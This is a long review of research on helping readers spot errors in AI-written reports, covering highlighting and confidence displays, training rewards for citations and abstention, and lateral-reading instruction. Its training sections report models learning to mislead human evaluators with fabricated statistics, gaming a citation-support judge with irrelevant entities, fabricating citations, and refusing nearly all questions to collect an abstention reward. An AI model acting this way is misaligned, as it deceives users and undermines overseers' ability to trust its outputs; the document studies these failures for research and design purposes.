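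Later studies show that results depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees AI answers with deliberate errors, along with reliable source texts. In the first experiment, about half of an answer about Beyoncé's films was wrong. Participants rated their trust in the AI system at 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer and between 3.21 and 3.62 for six versions that colour-coded how well the text matched the source. In the second experiment, five of the six versions raised trust significantly.

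Higher trust in a system that flags its own errors could be reasonable. Do and colleagues report that the colours raised trust among people who had initially thought the answer inaccurate and lowered it among those who had thought it accurate. They read this as better-calibrated trust. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate, and unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. Participants also always saw the plain version first. They never had to decide which statements were true, so the experiments didn't measure discernment.

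Hiding doubtful text can raise trust even more than highlighting it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested several versions of AI-written biographies with 148 people. Where the original said that someone moved "to Paris in 1950", one version left the doubtful part out and another said "to another country in the 1950s". People trusted both more than versions with highlights, and thought the answers were just as good. This may suit a system that usually flags text correctly. If it doesn't, readers lose true details and can't easily tell what is missing.

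Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did measure responses to right and wrong answers separately. Their 192 participants judged eight answers to difficult medical questions, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web first. The interface showed no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlights on words the model had been less sure of. The last column gives d′, calculated from the published rates:

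| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Scores for steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

Highlighted words significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. None of the designs significantly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, or how accurate their own answers were. When reasoning steps had scores, participants clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability instead of checking elsewhere.

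Highlighting can also make people too skeptical. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested highlights on uncertain words. According to a later summary by Warren and colleagues, the highlights reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. This fits the drop in trust that Li and Aral found with orange highlights. Bo and colleagues warn that such highlights show uncertainty about individual words, not about meaning. For example, a model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities but give a false date a high probability.

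*HoT* (2025) had models highlight the facts from the question that they used in their answers. The highlights helped people recognize right answers but tended to make wrong ones more convincing. When another model rated the highlights, low ratings were more than twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so showing readers the ratings might help them tell the two apart.

In a long report, colours can mark more text than readers have time to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a ranked list of doubtful points, each with a note on what might be wrong and how to check it. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, had to make five checks on each of two long AI answers, one with the list and one with confidence labels on sentences. On average, they spent 0.13 of the five checks on error-free text with the list and 1.75 with the labels. They also finished faster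 with the list, in 22 minutes rather than 29. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time with the list and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference wasn't significant.

The study counted wasted checks but not the errors that participants missed in text outside the list. One participant said that if the system left an error unmarked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating uncertainty in each part of an answer, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. The paper adds that methods based on consistency work worst on confident errors. If a model gives the same false date every time, comparing its answers won't reveal the error.

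### Confidence indicators

A confidence indicator states how sure the system is, so readers don't have to judge this from the report's tone. The largest recent test is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an October study that combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. It found that indicators do little. Four of the six authors list Meta, which has its own chatbot, as an affiliation, and one of those four now works at OpenAI. Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, although this finding hardly promotes them.

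In interviews, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high", and many wanted to see what the score was based on. They also liked source excerpts that opened within the answer.

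The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they checked its answers some of the time, most often by looking online or reviewing the sources it gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. As in earlier surveys, people may overstate how much they check.

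In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the designs showed only a confidence indicator, in the form of a label, a more prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others had source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence, and one had no indicator. Both right and wrong answers could appear with an indicator of high or low confidence.

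People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers 3.62. Their average ratings were also 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

The indicator in this experiment contained no information about correctness, so it couldn't have helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If the two effects add up, an indicator that was always right would have doubled the gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, while one that was always wrong would have removed it. The value of a confidence indicator depends on its accuracy, and even a perfect one might have only a modest effect.

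The type of indicator mattered little. Labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Ratings often didn't differ significantly from those with no indicator. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust or overall impression, while correctness had a very large effect. Trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, perhaps partly because it had started higher.

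Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a system by its accuracy. But readers of ordinary reports seldom find out whether what they read was accurate, so their first impression may be the only one they form. The study also used static screenshots, so participants couldn't open a source, and it didn't measure whether they would act on an answer.

### Prompts that slow the reader

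Warnings, delays and required steps slow readers down before they can accept a claim, without changing how the claim looks. Designers call this friction. It is meant to make people think more carefully, but there is little direct evidence that it does. General warnings, for example, did poorly in the review by Blanchard and colleagues.

Making readers spend time on an answer doesn't seem to be enough for them to tell whether it's right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone had to look at the conversation for at least 30 seconds, yet they rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones. Because everyone had to wait, the experiment can't show whether waiting helped. Participants in the study by Mei and colleagues had to check five points, mostly on Wikipedia, and give a reason for each judgement. They still got more than a quarter of these judgements wrong in both versions.

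Friction also takes up readers' time whether or not a claim needs checking. A 30-second pause at each of the 100 claims in the invented report would add 50 minutes, and many readers would probably start dismissing the prompts without checking anything. A prompt is more likely to be worthwhile if it appears only at the claims the conclusion depends on and opens the supporting passage.

### Choosing and testing a design

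| Design | Evidence | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | Faster than the full source, with similar discernment | Missing context | Readers reject true summaries |
| AI explanation | Fast, but readers accept far more wrong answers | Missed errors | Readers accept more false claims and open fewer sources |
| Support mark or badge | More trust and more attention to doubtful quotations; effect on discernment unknown | Regular spot checks of the marks | Readers accept false claims that have a badge |
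| Highlighting | Better accuracy in an early study, no clear gain in a later one | Clutter | Readers miss errors in unmarked text |
| Ranked list of doubts | Fewer wasted checks; accuracy gain not significant | Fragmented reading | Readers check only what is on the list |
| Confidence indicator | Small effect, similar for right and wrong answers | Explaining what it means | Readers accept confident errors |
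| Warning or pause | Little direct evidence | Time | Readers click through, or reject true and false claims alike |

To test one of these designs, a team needs to know which claims in a report are false. It can start with a real report, check every claim, and add the kinds of errors that AI systems make, such as a genuine figure attached to the wrong group. The false claims should be as detailed and well written as the true ones, as in the CSIRO study. The team should then have the software add the badges or highlights to the finished report, instead of placing them by hand, so that the test includes the mistakes the software would make in actual use.

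The team should randomly assign readers to the current design or the new one and ask them to accept or reject each claim, with "can't tell" as a separate option. It can then calculate two rates:

overreliance = false claims accepted / all false claims

underreliance = true claims rejected / all true claims

Calculating d′ as well can help show whether readers have simply become more sceptical. The team should also report overreliance separately for false claims with and without a mark, because an average could hide cases where the mark made an error more convincing. Time spent and sources opened can help explain the results, but an increase in either isn't a success in itself.

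Small tests can easily miss a useful effect. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of judgements of false claims needed in each group is:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the overreliance rates with the two designs. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 384 independent judgements per group. But one person's judgements tend to be alike. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.2 when planning their study. With that correlation and five false claims per reader, the team would need 1.8 times as many judgements, or about 140 readers per group, compared with 54 in the CSIRO study and 48 in the Villavicencio study.

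Before the test, the team should decide how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. At the CSIRO rates, a reader of the invented report who saw passages instead of explanations would accept about 8 fewer false claims but reject about 11 more true ones. Passages are the better choice if accepting a false claim does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That is likely for a medical report, where rejecting a true claim may only add a few minutes of checking, but less likely for a list of ideas to explore.

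## Training models to cite and specify only what they can support

Badges and highlights can only mark errors a model has already written. Developers can also change what the model writes by changing what its training rewards. Training may be one reason footnotes and exact figures have become such poor cues.

### How training can reward the look of support

Many developers train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will choose. The developers then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't check a claim, they have to judge it by how well supported it looks, so the reward model learns to score claims by appearance too. Voters in Search Arena, for example, favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, and a reward model trained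 on such votes would probably do the same.

Some earlier projects told human and AI judges to prefer more specific answers, as Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) note in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in reward models to quirks in their training data and suggests that standard training magnifies them.

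### A disputed experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Human evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

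| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

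Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the original study's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question experiments with the full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

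Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluation, and they still accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. But the original figures are now weak evidence about ordinary training. They may better describe what happens when the judge can't see the source, although even that is uncertain. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

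### What happens when users ask for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked at citations directly. The study compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to answer questions. Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one citation that was fabricated or didn't support the claim:

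| Model | Plain question | Asked for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained further | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The base models seldom cite anything, so their low rates aren't a sign of care. The 73.7% figure is corrected for errors in the automatic checking; the uncorrected figure is 57.2%. Answer length doesn't explain the increase. The further-trained models' rate was about 28 points lower when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations than when it asked for citations.

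Naboulsi also trained a preference model on only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause the fabrication, but that this isn't proven. The models may simply have followed the instruction to supply two citations. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for questions about obscure works, and it didn't. Most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Only an experiment that changes the reward could settle the question, and it would need to include larger models than these.

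### Why all-or-nothing marking favours a guess

Tests can encourage false detail even if no human rater is involved. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the student should always guess. If the question asks for a date, the student should write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", because only an exact date can earn the point.

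Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If p is the probability of being right and k is the penalty, the average score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

With a penalty of 1, a 20% guess scores −0.6 on average, and answering beats abstaining only if p is above 50%. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t):

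| Answer only if more than | Penalty | Average score at 20% | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% sure | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% sure | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% sure | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% sure | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

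The argument establishes the best strategy for a given marking scheme, but it doesn't measure how many false details in real reports come from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors arise earlier, when a model learns from text. If 20% of the birthdays in a base model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

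Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer difficult questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. When they also gave 0.05 points for abstaining, a model that hadn't first learned from examples of good searches ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, because refusing was much easier than searching and earned a small but certain reward.

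One training method varied the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. At the setting that worked best, abstaining earned about 0.13 points on a question that an earlier version of the model got right half the time, and about 0.45 on one it almost never got right. The method also adjusted the reward during training if the model abstained too often or too seldom.

With this reward, a model that had first been trained on examples got 52.9% of questions right, down from 55.2% with no reward for abstaining. But it got only about 28% wrong, down from about 44%, so it avoided roughly seven wrong answers for every right answer it lost. That would be a good trade for most research reports, though a user who can quickly test each suggestion might prefer more guesses.

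### Saying less instead of nothing

A report needn't drop a whole claim because one detail is doubtful. Goren and colleagues developed a method that makes doubtful claims less specific:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of vaguer versions. A birth date might become a month and year, then only a year.
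4. It keeps the most specific version that passes a chosen confidence threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. It combines the remaining claims into a new text.

In tests of five models on biographies and questions about other subjects, making doubtful claims vaguer left fewer errors than deleting them, for the same amount of retained detail. Averaged across different amounts of detail, the error rate was about 21% lower for biographies and 13% lower for the other subjects.

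To measure detail, Goren and colleagues counted how many people in the public database Wikidata fit a description:

detail = 1 − log(people who fit) / log(all people)

"Born in London" has a detail score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Suppose a model is 60% sure of London and 95% sure of England. If a correct answer earned its detail score, London would earn 0.23 points on average and England 0.27, so the vaguer answer would be the better choice. An examiner who accepted only "London" would give the model 0.6 points on average for that answer and nothing for "England".

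Goren and colleagues' method edits finished text, and they didn't use this score as a training reward. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also describes software that edits finished text, keeping, generalizing or omitting each claim according to how well the available evidence supports it. To train a model to write this way from the start, a developer would need a reward that gives partial credit for a correct but less specific answer.

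Vaguer answers can be less useful. Someone who needs a filing deadline can't do much with "in the spring". Readers may also like detail for its own sake, as when people preferred a narrow but wrong estimate of the number of UN members to a wide but correct one. But Goren and colleagues found that human and AI judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference varied with the model that wrote the answer. Their method changes only doubtful claims, which may be why the loss of detail bothered people less.

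### Can a model say how sure it is?

If a model is confident about its false claims, the editing method will leave them alone. Developers can try to train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, for example with a penalty of:

(stated confidence − result)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if its stated confidence is 60% and 0.36 if its stated confidence is 95%, so minimizing the penalty favors honest confidence.

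But a model's confidence can match its accuracy on average without helping a reader find the errors. If a model labelled all 100 claims in the invented report "80% sure", the labels would be correct on average, but they wouldn't show which 20 claims were false. The model also has to be less sure of the false claims than of the true ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined what stated confidence reflects in eight models. Each model answered questions and gave a confidence level for each answer. It was then given its answer again and had to either show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average.

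In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the probabilities they assigned to the answer options predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did. After Kumaran statistically removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with these probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (median AUC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49, about chance). A reader who sees "90% sure" may therefore learn mainly that the model wouldn't withdraw the claim.

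Developers can't always solve this by displaying the internal probabilities instead. For reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons, perhaps because these models' uncertainty is spread over many reasoning steps. Kumaran didn't train any model to report its confidence better, so the finding shows a difficulty for such training but doesn't prove it would fail.

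### Citing only what the system has opened

Developers don't have to rely on a model's confidence for claims with sources. The simplest rule is to let a system cite only pages it has visited. Rao and colleagues proposed this rule but didn't test it. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a small model that follows a similar rule. It reads a passage with a missing citation, searches for papers, and must choose one it has already retrieved from a scholarly database.

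This should prevent citations to works that don't exist, but the chosen paper may still not support the sentence.

### Rewarding support, and how models game the judge

A stronger approach is to reward a model when its sources support what it writes. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, did this with search agents that answer puzzle-like questions. They split each question into about ten statements that a complete answer should establish. A right answer earned most of the reward, and the rest depended on how many of the statements the agent's cited pages supported. The table shows results for the larger of their two models:

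| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported (of 10.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Reward for right answers and support | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Rewarding only right answers made the agent support fewer statements than before, because it learned to take shortcuts. Rewarding support reversed this, and the agent also answered more questions correctly than it did when rewarded only for right answers. But about a third of the statements still lacked support. The new reward also raised overall quality scores on full research reports, but those scores didn't cover citation accuracy.

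A model can learn to exploit a judge that checks whether its statements are supported, just as it can exploit a rater. Agents earned the extra reward only for supported statements that connected to their final answer. When the researchers removed that condition, agents learned to name people or places that fitted one statement but had nothing to do with the answer. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that agents couldn't raise their score by citing huge numbers of pages.

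The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 95% of 164 statements. But those statements came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate after the agent was trained against it.

The judge's instructions can also let unsupported claims through. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells its judge to rate a statement as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it, so a statement that presents one hospital's result as a national one might pass. Its citation reward is based 60% on content and 40% on structure, so an answer with perfectly structured citations that support nothing could still score 0.4 out of 1. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a similar reward, in which part of the score is the share of citations that match a stored source.

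Fixing one flaw in the training reward may create another, as the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests. The paper describes two methods for reducing reward models' preference for long answers that also made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall. A model that can't earn more reward by adding citations might instead make each claim easier to support, for instance by copying sentences from its sources. Developers can look for such changes after training by having people check a random sample of citations, with the sources open and enough time to read them.

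## Teaching readers to check

Readers can learn to check what a model writes. Much of the current advice on how to teach this comes from research on professional fact-checkers. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people think aloud as they judged live websites: ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University.

### How fact-checkers read a website

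In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organization of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't say which was more reliable, and 60% of the students judged the College's more reliable.

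The second task was to evaluate a website about the minimum wage. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind the site, through a research institute it had created. The third task was to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
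| Time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Identified the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to identify it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Quality of answer about the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers practised lateral reading, leaving the page early to search elsewhere. One spent eight seconds on the College's article before searching for the group's name. When he returned over a minute later, he knew what to look for. He noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and took it as a coded reference to students such as gay children. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

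Fact-checkers weren't always the fastest. They took 2 minutes 8 seconds on average to find the lawsuit's backer, compared with 1 minute 42 seconds for students. But 15 of the 25 students either never found the name or relied only on questionable sources. Fact-checkers read through the search results before choosing one, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. They also usually confirmed the name elsewhere.

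Leaving the page helps only if the reader can search well. One historian typed "minimum wage.com" into a search engine and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. She gave up and went back to the original site.

The study can't prove that leaving pages early caused the better judgements, because the groups also differed in age, occupation and knowledge of news sources. The minimum-wage task also favoured lateral reading, since neither the website nor the institute's site mentioned the firm. Still, the two historians who left pages quickly performed much more like the fact-checkers than like the other historians.

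### Why checklists can teach the wrong cues

Many schools and libraries teach students to judge a website with a checklist, which can range from five criteria to 30 questions. A common one, the CRAAP test, covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. These are sensible things to ask about, but students often look for the answers on the page, in details the publisher controls, such as a recent date, a named author, a list of references or an address ending in ".org".

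References were especially persuasive in the bullying task. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references below the College's article. One said the footnotes looked credible and concluded, "I can trust this site." Only six of the ten references were to journal articles. The others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs.

Wineburg and McGrew argue that checklists could make students easier to fool, though they didn't test a group that used one. Their argument applies even more strongly to AI reports. The invented report would easily pass most checklists because it has a recent date, 40 references and no typing errors.

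An off-topic answer would probably still seem relevant, because chatbots tend to echo the question. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), a study of 16 academic researchers using AI tools for their own work, calls this the "illusion of relevance". One participant wanted papers on storytelling in design. The answer mentioned storytelling in its first paragraph, but the papers it suggested weren't about storytelling. The participant reread the whole conversation before realizing that the mistake was the chatbot's.

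A checklist could still be useful if its questions required students to look beyond the report. Students can answer "Does the report cite a source?" from the report alone, but they have to search to answer "Who else has measured this, and what did they find?"

### Lateral reading in the classroom

High-school students can learn some of what fact-checkers do. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in an urban school district to give six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. Students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than matched students in regular classes.

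Education Week (2020) described what appears to be the same trial, with about 460 students in six high schools. It reported that the researchers had randomly assigned half the schools to the lessons, whereas the published paper describes matched groups. With only three schools in each group, even random assignment could leave large differences between them, such as an unusually good teacher in one group. Students took the tests at the start and end of the semester, so the results don't show how long the improvement lasted. The lessons also taught students to judge websites, which have owners to investigate.

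### Lateral reading without a publisher

An AI report may have no publisher to look up, so the reader has to investigate its claims and their sources instead. Suppose a report advises a clinic to buy a text-message reminder service and contains the sentence "The Institute for Appointment Research found that reminders halve missed appointments." The report, the institute and all the findings below are invented.

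1. Pick a claim that the conclusion rests on. The clinic has 1,000 appointments a month, and patients miss 200 of them at a cost of $20 each. The service costs $1,500 a month. If reminders prevent 100 missed appointments, they save $2,000 and the purchase makes sense. A much smaller effect would reverse the advice, so this claim is worth checking.
2. Search for the claim independently. The reader searches for "appointment reminders randomized trial", leaving out the institute's name and the word "halve". Searching for the report's exact words would mostly find pages that repeat them. The results include a review of several trials, in which reminders typically cut missed appointments from 20% to 15%.
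3. Look up the source. A search for the institute's name with the word "funding" finds a news article, which says that a company selling reminder software pays for its research.
4. Open the original study and compare it with the claim, using the checks described earlier for citations and figures. Missed appointments did fall by half in the institute's study, but the clinics had started charging for them in the same month.
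5. Return to the conclusion. A fall from 20% to 15% would prevent 50 missed appointments and save $1,000, which is less than the service costs. The evidence supports reminders, but not buying this service at this price.

The citation in this example is real and the study contains the reported result, so a reader who only opened the link might have accepted the claim. The independent search showed that the effect was unusually large, and the original study gave a likely reason.

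Finding the right passage can take persistence, because models reword their sources. One participant in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, but a search for "mind perception" found the passage.

Some readers ask a second chatbot instead. Another participant compared ChatGPT's answer with Gemini's and was reassured to find "some common answer". But two systems can make the same mistake because they learned from the same texts or found the same press release. Suppose the second chatbot agrees with 90% of the invented report's true claims. If it agrees with only 10% of the false ones, its agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 97%. If it agrees with 60% of the false ones, the probability rises only to 86%. The reader usually doesn't know which case applies. A second chatbot is more useful for finding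 disagreements to investigate or sources to open.

### Courses about AI

Explaining how chatbots work and why they make mistakes doesn't necessarily help people spot those mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year high-school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, with the rest as a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, the text also made students more likely to ignore correct suggestions.

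Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and asking again. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 students who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

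After accepting a poor prompt, students from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also matched the quality of the prompt more closely, and they scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). Their d′ (the measure of discernment used earlier) for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53 against 0.28, but this difference wasn't significant.

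This is the most encouraging of the AI trials, but timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 students who attended missed the test. The poor prompts tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, whereas a false claim in a research report can be specific and complete. The workshop also didn't teach students to check facts against outside sources, the skill readers of such reports need most.

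Questionnaires are a poor way to judge these courses. In the French study, students' answers about their own use and understanding of AI barely correlated with their scores on the problems (r = 0.01). *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy higher than the 133 in the control group did. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations. Neither result shows that anyone became better at recognizing a false answer. Feeling knowledgeable could even be a disadvantage. People with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

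### Learning to doubt everything

A course can make students reject more false claims simply by making them suspicious. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of two similar misinformation games, *Bad News*, mentioned earlier, and *Go Viral!* They measured how well players told true news from false separately from their general tendency to call news false.

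The players mainly became more suspicious. Their tendency to call news false rose by 0.57 standard deviations, significantly more than the 0.16 rise in the control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing. Their discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from the 0.09 improvement in the control groups.

In one experiment, players were still more suspicious 13 weeks later, but they had also taken the test several times. In another, without the repeated tests, the effect had disappeared after nine weeks.

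One follow-up also shows why a comparison group is necessary. A week after playing *Go Viral!*, people were better at telling true news from false than they had been before the game, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up used different news items, which were probably easier to judge.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Their larger sample could have revealed a small improvement that the earlier analysis missed, but sample size alone doesn't explain why only the earlier analysis found an increase in suspicion. The two analyses also covered different experiments and used different statistical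 models, and the dispute isn't settled.

Adding feedback exercises to inoculation games seems to help players discern misinformation. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) responds to concerns that these games may affect how people judge real news and that their benefits fade quickly without exercises to strengthen memory. An AI course could add feedback by letting students judge a claim, check it and then see the correct answer.

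Simply telling people to be sceptical seems less promising. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Urging participants to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### What people learn from AI's mistakes

Experience with AI errors teaches some people to check, but the lesson can be narrow. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of users said their trust hadn't changed after encountering such errors, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had first learned about the problem from an example in the survey.

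About 38% of participants said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said never. But some who claimed to check everything also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. Others checked only answers that seemed strange, which can catch an absurd answer but may miss a plausible false claim in a polished report.

Some of the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed had come across invented references before and now searched for every paper a chatbot suggested. But a successful check could lead to less checking afterward. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations in the past, looked up one of ChatGPT's and found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper. The participant accepted it as correct and didn't check the next two.

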